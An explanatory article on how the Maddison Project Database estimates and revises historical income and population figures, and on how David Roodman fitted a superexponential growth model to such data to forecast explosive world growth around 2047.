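# The Maddison Project Database and its use in forecasts of explosive economic growth

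## What is the Maddison Project Database, and how are its figures made and revised?

The Maddison Project Database is a collection of historical estimates of income per person and population. Its latest release, Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2023* (2023), covers 169 countries up to 2022, with estimates for a few of them going back to 1 CE. The economic historian Angus Maddison began the work, and scholars around the Groningen Growth and Development Centre in the Netherlands have continued it since 2010. Economists and historians use the figures to trace when and where people became richer. In reports for the American funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), David Roodman (2020) and Tom Davidson (2021) used long-run figures of this kind to ask whether the world economy might one day grow many times faster than it does now.

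### GDP, prices and international dollars

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of all final goods and services that a country produces in a year. Flour used to bake a loaf for sale isn't counted separately, because the price of the loaf already includes it. In a 2021 chapter for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, Bolt and van Zanden describe three ways to calculate GDP: adding up everyone's income, all spending on final goods, or the value that each industry adds to its inputs. Historians mix the three, depending on what the archives hold. GDP divided by population is GDP per person, or income per person. The sum of GDP over all countries, adjusted for inflation, is gross world product (GWP).

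Comparing countries' GDP, or adding it up, requires converting it to a common currency. Market exchange rates make poor countries look poorer than they are, because housing, local transport and haircuts are not traded across borders and cost less in those countries. Economists therefore convert at purchasing power parity (PPP), the rate at which money buys the same amount in each country. If a basket of goods costs $100 in the United States and 1,000 pesos elsewhere, the PPP rate is ten pesos to the dollar, whatever the market exchange rate is. The converted figures are in international dollars, each of which buys what a US dollar bought in the United States in a stated year.

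Maddison measured incomes in 1990 international dollars, calculated with the Geary–Khamis method of averaging prices across countries. Bolt, Inklaar and colleagues (2018) note in *Rebasing 'Maddison'* that this method understates prices in poor countries and so overstates their incomes. The Project's recent releases use 2011 dollars. American prices rose by 59% between 1990 and 2011, so the same income is a much smaller figure in 1990 dollars than in 2011 dollars.

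The prices come from the International Comparison Program, a survey the World Bank runs every few years. Each round yields a benchmark, which is a comparison of income levels between countries in one year. Most arguments over the database have been about which benchmark to use.

### From Maddison's books to the Project

Maddison was a professor of economics at Groningen. His 1995 estimates covered 56 countries, according to Tupy's *Humanity's remarkable economic history* (2018), and his later books, including *The World Economy* (2001), extended them to most of the world and back to Roman times. He was willing to publish estimates even when he had little evidence for them. Bolt and van Zanden (2013), in *The First Update of the Maddison Project*, describe this as a deliberate strategy, because he expected specialists to disagree and do the research that would prove him wrong, which many did.

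Maddison's last dataset, *Maddison Database 2010* (2010), gives population, GDP and GDP per person from 1 to 2008 CE. Roodman's world series mainly uses this dataset, with some later Project revisions, and takes its figures before 1 CE from other sources.

Maddison's close colleagues started the Project in March 2010, a month before he died. Under the founding plan, which they discussed with him, four scholars were to coordinate the work and an advisory board was to assess new estimates. The plan also froze Maddison's own series as of April 2010, so that users can still consult it as he left it.

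The core of the database is each country's GDP per person and population, which can be multiplied to give total GDP. Coverage of larger areas varies. The data catalogue GHDx lists regional and world figures back to Roman times for both Maddison's own dataset and the 2013 release. The 2023 release includes aggregate regions as well as countries. In the OECD chapter, Bolt and van Zanden start their world average of GDP per person in 1820, the first year for which they can estimate every major region. Their average rises from $1,174 in 1820 to $14,700 in 2016, in 2011 dollars.

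### Back-projection

An income figure for 1820 usually combines a benchmark for a recent year with a series of growth rates running back from that year. National statistical offices supply the growth rates for recent decades. For earlier periods, historians reconstruct them from censuses, tax records, trade statistics, wages and prices. Bolt and van Zanden liken this work to a jigsaw puzzle with missing pieces.

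Back-projection combines income in a benchmark year with growth rates to estimate income in earlier years. Dividing income in the benchmark year by one plus that year's growth rate gives income in the year before. For example, a country with an income of $10,300 in 1990, after growing by 3% that year, had $10,000 in 1989. Repeating this with each earlier year's growth rate, 170 divisions in all, gives a figure for 1820 without comparing prices between countries in that year.

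The choice of benchmark can greatly change estimates of past income. In an invented example, a country's income per person grew tenfold between 1820 and 1990, and by another half between 1990 and 2011. A 1990 benchmark of $6,000 therefore implies $600 for 1820 and $9,000 for 2011. A price survey for 2011 then shows that goods there cost more than assumed, so income that year was only $5,400 in the same dollars. Dividing this by the fifteenfold growth since 1820 lowers the 1820 estimate to $360.

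| Income per person (invented) | With the 1990 benchmark | With the 2011 benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | $9,000 | $5,400 |
| 1990 | $6,000 | $3,600 |
| 1820 | $600 | $360 |

Both columns use the same growth rates, with no new evidence about 1820, but the right-hand column puts the country's income per person below $400 a year in 1990 international dollars. Maddison took $400 as subsistence income, the least a person can live on. A population can fall below that level during a famine or civil war but cannot stay there for decades, so economic historians use it as a rough check on back-projections.

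In practice, benchmarks often conflict with growth series. Bolt and colleagues explain this conceptually, noting that a national inflation index tracks the goods one country buys, while a comparison between two countries has to weigh the goods of both, and these baskets diverge over a century. Errors also contribute, because price surveys contain mistakes and growth statistics become unreliable during wars and high inflation. Maddison attributed the discrepancies more to the surveys than to the growth rates, and kept using a single benchmark.

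The data behind that benchmark varied in quality. According to the OECD chapter, 43 countries with almost 80% of world GDP had proper price surveys or an equivalent. For the other 113, Maddison relied on proxies and the Penn World Table, another dataset of international incomes. Some of the underlying prices came from cost-of-living data for expatriates and diplomats.

### Four releases

The January 2013 release kept the 1990 benchmark but changed the growth series. Bolt and van Zanden kept Maddison's numbers wherever nobody had better ones. Most of the new research covered the centuries before 1820, where the evidence is weakest. It led them to change every income figure before 1600. The estimate for Western Europe in 1500 rose from $771 to perhaps $1,200 or more, in 1990 dollars, which implies slower growth over the next three centuries than Maddison had thought. They also coloured the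 spreadsheet's cells by origin, from black for official statistics to red for guesses. They considered printing margins of error, but decided that these would make subjective judgements look objective.

In 2018 the Project replaced its single benchmark with several. Bolt, Robert Inklaar, Herman de Jong and van Zanden used the price surveys made since 1950 and, for earlier years, historians' direct comparisons of incomes in two or more countries. Such comparisons existed for 36 of the 77 countries with income figures before 1950. The team interpolated between benchmarks and, as before, projected backward from the earliest one. One attraction of this method was that a new World Bank survey could no longer change the nineteenth-century estimates.

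The drawback was that income levels no longer matched growth rates. The 2018 release therefore included two series, one for comparing income levels between countries in a given year and one for measuring growth over time. The two can differ widely. Swiss income in 1872 was 67% of the American level in the first series and over 150% in the second.

Bolt and colleagues had a good argument for trusting the direct historical comparisons over back-projection. Price levels tend to rise with income, so the prices each series implies can be used to check it. Back-projection put Swiss prices in 1872, 1910 and 1929 at around 30% of American ones, a ratio found in 2011 in countries such as Bangladesh and Yemen. The direct comparisons put them between 71% and 98%. Bolt and colleagues note that Switzerland is the extreme case, but Britain, France and the Netherlands showed the same problem to a lesser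 degree.

Two years later, the Project partly reversed its 2018 change of method. The notes to the next release, Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison Project Database 2020* (2020), explain that applying that method systematically gave results that conflicted with what economic historians now think. Van Zanden's blog post *In Maddison's footsteps* (2020) recounts that an attempt to use the 2011 benchmark alone had given worse results, making Iraq the richest country in the world in 1914 and putting Peru below subsistence for long periods.

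According to Van Zanden, Iraq had grown rich because the price of oil rose, without much growth in output. GDP growth at constant prices does not include such a gain. Starting from Iraq's high income in 2011 and working backwards with slow growth rates therefore gives a high income in the distant past. In Peru, by contrast, output grew but the relative prices of exports probably fell.

Bolt and van Zanden then tested three candidates: the 1990 benchmark, the 2011 benchmark, and a multiple-benchmark series like the Penn World Table's. The 1990 version accounted for 65% of the variation in independent comparisons of incomes before 1940, and the other two for about 57%. The share of observations below subsistence was 1% with the 1990 benchmark, 1.8% with the 2011 benchmark and 2.6% with multiple benchmarks. The multiple-benchmark series put Peru below subsistence for much of the nineteenth century,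 although Peru's growth series is among the best available.

These tests make a fairly convincing case against 2011 as an anchor for the distant past, but they are less decisive against the 2018 method. In a further check against indirect estimates by the economic historian Leandro Prados de la Escosura, the 1990 and multiple-benchmark versions came out close together. The multiple-benchmark series used in the tests was also a plain back-projection before 1950, without the historical comparisons built into the 2018 release. However, that release had its own problem with subsistence, as its makers counted fifteen countries with average incomes below $700, their subsistence line in 2011 dollars.

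As a compromise, the 2020 release used the 1990 benchmark for the historical period and the 2011 benchmark for recent income levels (Groningen Growth and Development Centre, *Maddison Project Database 2020*, 2020). Bolt and van Zanden adjusted growth rates between 1990 and 2011 to make each country's series pass close to both benchmarks, so growth in those decades no longer simply follows the national accounts.

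The 2023 release continued this approach. The accompanying paper, Bolt and van Zanden's *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2024), keeps the 1990 benchmark, integrates the 2011 benchmark for the years after 1990, and adds a new comparison between the United States and Britain for 1909. The release also includes income series for 13 countries that begin centuries before the Industrial Revolution, according to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024). In August 2026 it was still the latest release on the Centre's list.

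### Britain and the United States

In Maddison's back-projection, Britain was about 40% richer than the United States until the 1870s, and the United States overtook it only in the early twentieth century. Marianne Ward and John Devereux compared the two countries directly and concluded that the United States was already ahead in the 1870s. The 2018 release adopted their comparisons for 1872 and 1910, so its estimates show the two countries as roughly equal until 1870.

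In *The Known Unknowns of Historical GDP Estimates* (2022), the economic historian Joe Francis objected that this was only one of the available answers. He pointed out that earlier comparisons by the same two scholars suggest another, in which Britain caught up with a richer United States between 1830 and 1870 and then fell behind again. He argued that if historians cannot settle the matter for two of the countries with the most data, relative incomes elsewhere may be unknowable.

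The Project's own figures partly support him. In 2011 dollars, British income per person in 1870 is $3,846 in the 2018 series for levels, $5,716 in the 2018 series for growth, and $5,829 in the Bolt and van Zanden chapter. Compared with the American figure from the same source, Britain is 3%, 53% and 21% richer, respectively.

Bolt and colleagues conceded much of the point. They admitted that several comparisons lay well away from their line, and offered the 2018 release as a snapshot of current research, not a true account of past incomes. The Project later chose a better comparison, a study by Pieter Woltjer that found American income 26% above British in 1907–09. Projecting that gap backwards using each country's growth rates puts the two level in 1880.

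Bolt and van Zanden also maintain that the Anglo-American case is unusual. In the OECD chapter they aimed to correct a series wherever a good historical comparison differed from the back-projection by more than 10%, and found that most comparisons fell within that margin. This is somewhat reassuring, but only for the countries and years that historians have compared in this way. They have hardly begun this work for Africa and large parts of Asia. Francis's objection also matters for world totals. GWP is a sum of levels, so a wrong level for a large country distorts the total for every year calculated from that level.

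### How a new study enters, and the case of China

Most revisions begin with research done outside Groningen, when a historian reconstructs one country's GDP and publishes the result. The Project's scholars assess the study, and the new growth rates replace the old ones, while the benchmark does not change. The database lists the original studies, and anyone who plots the data or analyses fewer than twelve countries has to cite them.

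Some 15 to 20 specialists take part in the process, and many have spent years on their own series. Keeping the whole database consistent can conflict with what a specialist believes about one country. Van Zanden recalls sending a scholar a corrected series for his country, and the team reconsidered after the scholar wrote back that the Project was "robbing" him of its history.

China shows how much one study can change a country's figures. Official Chinese statistics report very fast growth since 1952. Projecting that growth backwards from the 2011 benchmark puts income per person below $700 in every year before 1979, which Bolt and colleagues found would mean utter destitution for well over a century. Income per person in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the poorest country in the 2011 survey, was $680.

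The economist Harry Wu, who had worked on the problem with Maddison, produced an alternative series with slower Chinese growth. Slower growth to the same end point implies a higher starting point, so the Project's estimates of Chinese income in the 1950s rose when it adopted Wu's figures. The OECD chapter gives a figure of $799 for 1950. China is large enough that the change also raised estimated world output in the 1950s and lowered estimated world growth since then.

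## How much is known about output and population before 1820?

Official GDP figures began only around the Second World War. Historians can build similar figures from statistical yearbooks, which began in the nineteenth century. For earlier years, they work from documents that people kept for other reasons, such as tax rolls, farm accounts and parish registers. A few countries have plenty of these, but there is very little evidence for most of the world before 1500.

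### Four grades of evidence

The colours in the Maddison Project's spreadsheet show how the makers of each figure arrived at it, an approach the economic historian Stephen Broadberry suggested. Bolt and van Zanden list four grades:

- official estimates by national statistical offices or international agencies
- historical estimates using the same methods and a similarly broad range of data
- historical estimates from indirect indicators, such as wages or town populations
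- "guesstimates".

The grades are only a rough guide to reliability. Some official statistics are weak, and historians may know more about medieval England than about nineteenth-century Africa. For Sierra Leone, an estimate from the buying power of exports has income per person falling from $1,600 in 1870 to $646 in 1950. Another, which relies largely on wages, has it rising from $348 to $556. (All incomes in this section are in 1990 international dollars.)

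The Project does not publish margins of error, but some of the country studies do. Broadberry's *The Industrial Revolution and the Great Divergence*, a survey of this research, gives margins of error for Japanese GDP of 5–15% for 1600–1846, 15–25% for 1250–1450 and more than 25% before 1150. These margins are the researchers' own judgements.

### Estimating output in medieval England

England is probably the best-documented economy of the period. Broadberry and colleagues estimated its output back to 1270, starting with farming. Medieval manors kept accounts of the land, crops and animals on the lord's own farm. The team multiplied each crop's acreage by its yield per acre, did much the same for livestock, and used prices to combine wheat, wool and other products into a total. For later centuries they used inventories of dead farmers' goods and then farmers' own accounts.

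For industry, the team took wool and cloth from export records, tin from the duties paid on it, and iron from a list of blast furnaces. Their construction figures combine cathedral building with an index of housebuilding based on population and the share of people in towns. Their estimates for services are rougher, and they assumed that housing and domestic service grew as fast as the population. For population, they used other scholars' reconstruction from parish registers back to 1541, and before that the number of tenants on a sample of manors. On these figures, output per person grew by 0.18% a year between the 1270s and 1700, and by 0.48% a year from 1700 to 1870.

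Few countries have records this good. For places such as Italy and Spain, historians use a short cut that needs only wages, prices and town populations. It starts from the demand for food, which the economic historian Robert Allen modelled as

ln c = a − 0.6 ln p + 0.1 ln q + 0.5 ln y

where c is food consumption per person, a is a constant, p is the price of farm goods, q is the price of everything else (both relative to the general price level), and y is real income per person. Wages usually stand in for income, which is what historians are trying to find. If the country feeds itself, c times the population is farm output. Dividing farm output by one minus the non-farm share of the economy then gives total output, with the share of people living in towns standing in for the non-farm share.

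In a hypothetical example, real wages rise by 10% and relative prices stay the same, so food consumption per person rises by about 5%. The share of people living in towns grows from 10% to 20%. Dividing by the remaining share, now 0.8 instead of 0.9, adds another 12.5%, so estimated output per person rises by 18%. Most of that increase comes from the town share, which can be a poor measure of work outside farming. In England around 1570, only 3.5% of people lived in towns, but men's wills suggest that about 40% of men worked outside farming and other primary production. Historians therefore look for independent checks, and for Spain they later estimated farm output directly from tithes, the share of the harvest owed to the church.

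### The $400 floor and Gregory Clark's attack

For much of the world in the first millennium, Maddison had no such evidence and assumed that average income was at subsistence, which he set at $400 a year. According to Broadberry, he started from the World Bank's 1990 line for extreme poverty, a dollar a day or $365 a year, and went slightly higher because every society has a rich elite. Bolt and van Zanden put subsistence lower, at $250–300, and conclude that many pre-industrial societies were well above it.

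In a 2009 review of Maddison's *Contours of the World Economy 1-2030 AD*, the economic historian Gregory Clark called the figures before 1820 "fictions" and argued that Maddison's $400 income floor was far too low. Of 27 incomes that Maddison gave for countries and regions in 1000 CE, 26 lay between $400 and $450. Clark argued that Maddison had not measured these incomes but assigned them to any society that seemed primitive enough. Since nearly every country was well above $400 by 1820, growth between 1000 and 1820 followed automatically. Clark noted that with a floor of $700, there would have been no growth between 1 CE and 1820.

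Clark also objected to how Maddison filled the gaps between dates. In his estimates, Austria, Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland all grow at exactly 0.170% a year from 1500 to 1820.

Clark had several kinds of evidence that early incomes were higher:

- **Food.** By Clark's calculation, $400 a year buys about 1,500 kilocalories of bread a day, with nothing left for clothing or shelter. Anthropologists have found a median of 2,340 kilocalories among modern hunter-gatherers and shifting cultivators, and much of that is meat, which costs more.
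- **Height.** People tend to grow taller when they eat better. Men in Stone Age Europe averaged about 169 cm, slightly more than Englishmen around 1820, whose income Maddison put at over $1,700.
- **Wages.** In a society with an average income of $400, a day's unskilled work would buy about 1.5 kg of bread. In England in 1209 it bought 7 kg.

Broadberry's main reply is that a daily wage is a poor guide to yearly income unless one knows how many days people worked. English workers worked more and more days between the Black Death and the Industrial Revolution, so output per person could rise while the daily wage stayed the same. Clark's series for British income assumes a constant number of days, so it follows the daily wage closely. Clark had complained that there was little direct evidence for longer working years. In 2019 Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf supplied some by comparing daily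 wages with the earnings of workers on annual contracts.

In *The Malthus delusion*, Persson made a broader complaint about an earlier book by Clark, arguing that Clark dismissed Maddison's painstaking work because it did not fit the Malthusian theory that population growth always cancels out gains in income.

The reply about working days is a good defence of growth in England after 1300, but it doesn't address diets or heights, or support the figures for 1000 CE. Broadberry does not really defend those figures either. He describes much of Maddison's data before 1870 as guesswork, and agrees with Clark that economists have tested theories on it without regard for its fragility.

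### What later research changed

Newer estimates support Clark on the level of medieval incomes, but not on the lack of growth. Bolt and van Zanden's 2013 figures, which follow the country studies, show where growth happened:

| Income per person | 1348 | 1800 |
|---|---|---|
| England | $919 | $2,200 |
| Holland | $876 | $2,609 |
| Spain | $907 | $916 |
| Northern Italy | $1,486 | $1,336 |

Maddison estimated more or less continuous growth throughout Western Europe. It now looks as if incomes around the North Sea more than doubled, while those in the Mediterranean did not grow.

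Maddison's income estimates for Asia seem more accurate for the 1820s than for earlier centuries. Kenneth Pomeranz and other historians had argued that Maddison understated Asian incomes, and that China kept level with Europe until about 1800. But research on the 1820s found that incomes in the Yangzi delta, the richest part of China, were only about half those in the Netherlands, and Pomeranz now dates the divergence between China and Europe to the eighteenth century. For earlier periods, Maddison's Chinese figures do seem too low. Broadberry estimates Chinese income per person at about $1,000 around the year 1000, compared with $723 for England in 1086. He dates Europe's lead over Asia from about 1700, whereas Maddison thought it had emerged by 1500 at the latest.

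The Groningen Growth and Development Centre still agrees with one part of the older picture, that there were only pockets of growth before 1820 and that the world economy as a whole accelerated after that.

### Where ancient population totals come from

World output also depends on population. For dates before 1500, most population series can be traced to one book, the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. McEvedy was a psychiatrist who wrote historical atlases for general readers. Guinnane (2021) found in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* that Maddison, who used the book extensively, changed only 23% of its country figures for the year 1000 and 40% of those for 1500.

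Guinnane worked out how McEvedy and Jones got their population figures. Where they could, they started from a country's first census and worked backwards. This can be accurate if parish registers record births and deaths, as in England. But modern censuses began only in the late eighteenth century, and most countries have no such registers for earlier times. Elsewhere, McEvedy and Jones estimated how many people a type of economy could feed, or copied growth rates from countries they thought similar. For example, they put Afghanistan's population at half of Iran's in every year before 1900.

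They also assumed that population had grown along a smooth, rising curve, and defended their world total for 1 CE partly on the grounds that it fitted such a curve. This is a problem for anyone using the figures to test whether growth was accelerating.

For the period before 10,000 BCE there is even less. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses figures that the ecologist Edward Deevey published in 1960: 125,000 people a million years BCE, one million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. The middle figure is an inhabited area of 85 million square kilometres multiplied by a density of 0.012 people per square kilometre. McEvedy and Jones based their own estimate for this period partly on the density of living gorillas, according to Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*

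Roodman writes that published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%. That is about right for 1000 CE but too low for 1 CE, for which the estimates in the U.S. Census Bureau's table *Historical Estimates of World Population* range from 170 million to 400 million.

Agreement between these totals is weak evidence that they are accurate, because scholars copied and adjusted one another's work. McEvedy and Jones wanted to stay close to earlier totals, and Maddison and others then borrowed from their work. Even for the centuries after 1650, *Historical Population Estimates* (Caldwell and Schindlmayr, 2002) traces the consensus largely to one scholar, Walter Willcox, whose figures others modified and the United Nations endorsed. Estimates for a single region can differ much more. In the early twentieth century, scholars put the population of North America north of Mexico City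 before European contact at between 1.2 million and 18 million, and later work narrowed the range only to 1.2–6.1 million.

### How large could the errors be?

The History Database of the Global Environment (HYDE), which climate researchers use for past land use and population, includes error ranges. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) gives these as ±25% for 1700, ±50% for 850 and ±75% for 1 CE. It gives ±95% for 10,000 BCE, but the printed range, from under 10,000 people to 8.9 million, is closer to the ±100% that Roodman quotes.

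Ranges this wide leave even the direction of change uncertain. Roodman's series puts the population at 168 million in 1 CE and 265 million in 1000. An uncertainty of ±75% gives a range of 42 million to 294 million for 1 CE. Interpolating between HYDE's dates gives about ±46% for 1000, or 143 million to 387 million. Within these ranges, the population could have grown ninefold or fallen by half over the millennium.

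Published estimates sometimes disagree about whether the world's population rose or fell over a few centuries. The French demographer Jean-Noël Biraben estimates that it fell from 255 million in 1 CE to 206 million in 400, while McEvedy and Jones estimate that it rose from 170 million to 190 million.

A halving between 1 and 1000 CE is still much less likely than the ranges alone might suggest. Klein Goldewijk and colleagues based the ranges partly on their own judgement and deliberately made them cautious. They say that values outside the ranges are very unlikely, but give no probability. The errors for the two years may also be correlated. If a historian works backwards from 1000 to 1 CE, a total that is too high in 1000 will usually be too high in 1 CE as well, and the growth between them could still be about right, unless the assumed growth rate is wrong. Correlation between countries,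 however, makes the world total less certain, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out.

### World income by two methods

Maddison built up world income per person from estimates for countries and regions. The economist J. Bradford De Long took a different route in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), and Roodman compares the results:

| World income per person | Maddison | De Long's method |
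|---|---|---|
| 1 CE | $467 | $404 |
| 1000 | $453 | $494 |
| 1500 | $566 | $512 |

De Long noticed that between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, world population grew faster when income was higher. Each additional percentage point of annual population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. He assumed that the same relationship held earlier, when food supply limited population, and used it to infer income from population growth. When population is barely growing, the method gives an income of about $340 per person. The estimate of $494 for 1000 CE corresponds to population growth of about 0.13% a year.

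The column above leaves out another adjustment that De Long preferred. Standard measures of growth largely miss the value of new kinds of goods, so he multiplied growth since 1800 by an additional factor of four, which cuts income in 1 CE to $109. Roodman rejects this adjustment because goods also improved before 1800, by an amount nobody can measure.

Roodman's objection to the main method is more serious. De Long took the relationship from a period when the world was escaping Malthusian limits and applied it to one when those limits still held. The method also depends on the same doubtful population figures. Within the error ranges above, average population growth between 1 and 1000 could have been anywhere from −0.07% to 0.22% a year, which by De Long's rule is a difference of more than $300 in income. Newberry nonetheless prefers De Long's series, partly because it provides a world average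 and goes back before 1 CE.

Maddison's figures do not depend on population growth in this way, but they are still affected by the $400 floor and the low estimates for China. China had perhaps a fifth of the world's people in 1000 CE, and Maddison put its income per person below $500. Raising that to Broadberry's $1,000 would add roughly $100 to the world average of $453, nearly as much as the growth Maddison found between 1000 and 1500. The average for 1500 would have to rise too, since both China and Western Europe now look richer in that year than Maddison thought.

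## How did David Roodman turn the record into a forecast?

Roodman built a single series for world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and fitted an equation to it in which the economy's growth rate depends on its size. The equation, extended beyond 2019, gives infinite world output around 2047, a result he doesn't take literally. His technical paper dates from June 2020, and he posted it on a preprint server in May 2026. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) explains the work in plainer language.

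### Where the numbers come from

Each GWP figure is population multiplied by income per person, in 1990 international dollars.

| Years | Population | Income per person |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | McEvedy and Jones | $400, Maddison's subsistence income |
| 5000 BCE–1400 CE | McEvedy and Jones | Maddison for 1 and 1000 CE, interpolated for other years |
| 1500–2010 | Maddison | Maddison, with Project revisions for Western Europe |
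| After 2010 | United Nations | International Monetary Fund (IMF) growth rates |

McEvedy and Jones give population for many more early dates than Maddison gives incomes. Roodman filled the gaps by assuming that the logarithm of income moves in step with the logarithm of population. For example, population was 265 million in 1000, 360 million in 1300 and 438 million in 1500. On a logarithmic scale, it had covered 61% of the distance by 1300:

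ln(360/265) ÷ ln(438/265) = 0.306 ÷ 0.502 = 0.61

Income per person was $453 in 1000 and $625 in 1500. If it had also covered 61% of the distance by 1300, it was

453 × (625/453)^0.61 = $551

Multiplying $551 per person by 360 million people gives a GWP of $198 billion for 1300. This calculation uses no evidence about incomes in 1300, and the same rule supplies the incomes for half of the 36 points in Roodman's preferred sample. The rule can also get the direction of change wrong. Historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death, when population fell, but in this series world income per person falls from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400.

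The $625 for 1500 exceeds Maddison's $566 because of the Project's higher estimates for Western Europe. The world figure for 1000 stayed at $453, so the revision raises estimated growth between 1000 and 1500. In the revised series, income per person grew by 0.06% a year in those centuries and by 0.04% a year from 1500 to 1820. GWP growth still speeds up after 1500, but only because population growth does.

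Before 1 CE, growth in the series comes almost entirely from population. GWP rises 49-fold between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, from $1.6 billion to $78.4 billion. Population grows by a factor of 42, and income per person, which starts from an assumed $400, grows by a factor of 1.17. Any acceleration in this part of the record therefore comes mainly from the population estimates of McEvedy and Jones, who assumed that population followed a smooth, rising curve.

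### Von Foerster's doomsday and Kremer's theory

The equation goes back to November 1960, when the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published a paper in *Science* called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". According to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026), they fitted a curve to 24 historical estimates of world population. The larger the population, the faster it grew in percentage terms. Population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960. On their curve, the doubling time would shrink to five years by 2016 and six months by late 2025, and population would become infinite in November 2026.

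The exact date was a joke. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who points out that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, notes that von Foerster did not expect the population to become infinite, because he thought social, biological or ecological limits would hold it down.

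The day has now passed, with a little over 8 billion people alive. The equation was fairly accurate until about 1993, more than thirty years after publication. But population growth had already peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, and it has since halved as people have chosen to have fewer children. Neither the equation's good fit to 2,000 years of data nor its decent forecasts after publication showed that the relationship was breaking down.

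In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer extended the population series back a million years and gave the equation an economic basis. In his theory, more people have more ideas, and better ideas raise output. As long as income per person stays near subsistence, the extra output supports more people, who have more ideas. Roodman kept this feedback loop but applied it to GWP, which he considers a better indicator of the capacity to innovate.

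### Why the equation reaches infinity

Leaving out randomness, the equation is

growth rate = sY^B + δ

where Y is GWP in billions of dollars, s is a constant that sets the overall pace, and δ is a constant rate of gain or loss, such as the wearing out of machines. The number that matters most is B, the scale effect. If B is zero, the growth rate is the same at every size, which is ordinary exponential growth. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, which is superexponential growth. Kremer's estimate of B, for population up to 1960, was 1.22.

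If B is positive, GWP reaches infinity in a finite time, which Roodman calls an explosion, because each doubling takes less time than the one before. If B is 1 and δ is zero, for example, the growth rate doubles whenever GWP doubles. If the first doubling then takes 32 years, the next ones take 16, 8, 4 and so on, and these times never add up to more than 64 years. With a smaller B the intervals shrink more slowly, but their sum is still finite. The time left until the explosion is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate.

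Roodman uses an example to show why growth might accelerate like this. An economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and the better technology doubles it again, to four units. The economy now has four times as much to reinvest, so it adds four units to each input instead of one. The inputs triple, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, from 4 to 36.

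Standard growth models avoid this result by assuming that technology and the labour force grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output. Roodman argues, fairly, that these models produce steady growth only because their makers assumed it.

### What the random term adds

Roodman added a random term because history does not follow a smooth curve, using mathematics that economists had developed for share prices. Random shocks push GWP up or down at every instant, and growth continues from the new level, so an early shock can have large effects much later. In one set of 20 simulated histories starting in 10,000 BCE, GWP exploded by 3000 BCE in one, while in others it had not exploded by 5000 CE.

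The random term also helps with the uneven spacing of the data. The first two observations are 5,000 years apart and the last two only nine. Kremer's method attached a single error to each interval, so it didn't account for how shocks within an interval build on one another. Roodman tested both methods on simulated histories for which he knew the true B. The estimates of B from Kremer's method had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for Roodman's.

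Roodman had hoped randomness would make explosion possible but not inevitable. But in the fitted model, the chance that GWP would never explode, starting from its 2019 level, was about 1 in 10^69. That figure assumes the form of the equation is right.

### From the fitted values to 2047

Roodman's preferred estimates are s = 0.000147 and B = 0.552, with δ too small to matter today. GWP in 2019 was $73,640 billion, so the growth rate after 2019 should be

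0.000147 × 73,640^0.552 = 0.000147 × 486 ≈ 0.071

or about 7% a year. Without shocks, the time left until explosion is 1 ÷ (0.552 × 0.071), or about 25 years. The random term pushes the median explosion year back slightly, to 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years on either side.

Actual growth has been less than half as fast as the equation implies. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025) puts world growth at −2.7% in 2020, 6.6% in 2021, 3.8% in 2022, 3.5% in 2023 and 3.3% in 2024. A Chinese news report on the IMF's October 2026 outlook, *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026), gives 3.5% for 2025 and a projected 3.1% for 2026. Growth averages 3.0% a year over the seven years. GWP will have grown by about 23% between 2019 and 2026, whereas the equation without shocks gives about 80%.

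This shortfall is consistent with the model, because the fitted random term is very large. For 2019 it implies yearly shocks with a standard deviation of about ten percentage points. By a rough calculation, one in six simulated paths would have grown as slowly as the real economy did. But world growth varies by far less than that in a normal year. Roodman had chosen a form for the random term that kept the mathematics solvable, and he warned that its estimate of the size of the shocks might be wrong.

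The forecast also depends on which data go in:

| Data used | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because earlier figures are especially conjectural, and because language had by then changed how ideas spread. He prefers data at ten-year intervals because annual figures include booms and recessions that soon reverse, which can pull down the estimate of B. These reasons are sensible, but he calls the preference mild, and using annual data instead moves the date by about 25 years.

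### Does it matter that the old figures are so uncertain?

All these fits give less weight to older observations. Roodman took the error ranges from the HYDE database and set each observation's weight at 1/(1 + 2h²), where h is the range as a fraction. A figure for 10,000 BCE, with a range of ±100%, counts a third as much as a modern one.

He also refitted the preferred model after lowering every GWP figure in line with its error range, which divided the oldest by about 2.7 and left the newest almost unchanged. B fell to 0.49 and the median explosion year moved to 2050. When he raised every figure instead, B rose to 0.62 and the median year moved to 2043.

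These are small changes, but the test covers only errors that all run in the same direction. The estimate of B depends on growth between dates, where such errors partly cancel out. Errors in opposite directions would not, as the figures for 1 and 1000 CE show:

| GWP, billions of 1990 dollars | 1 CE | 1000 CE | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman's series | 78 | 120 | +53% |
| All figures lowered | 37 | 76 | +105% |
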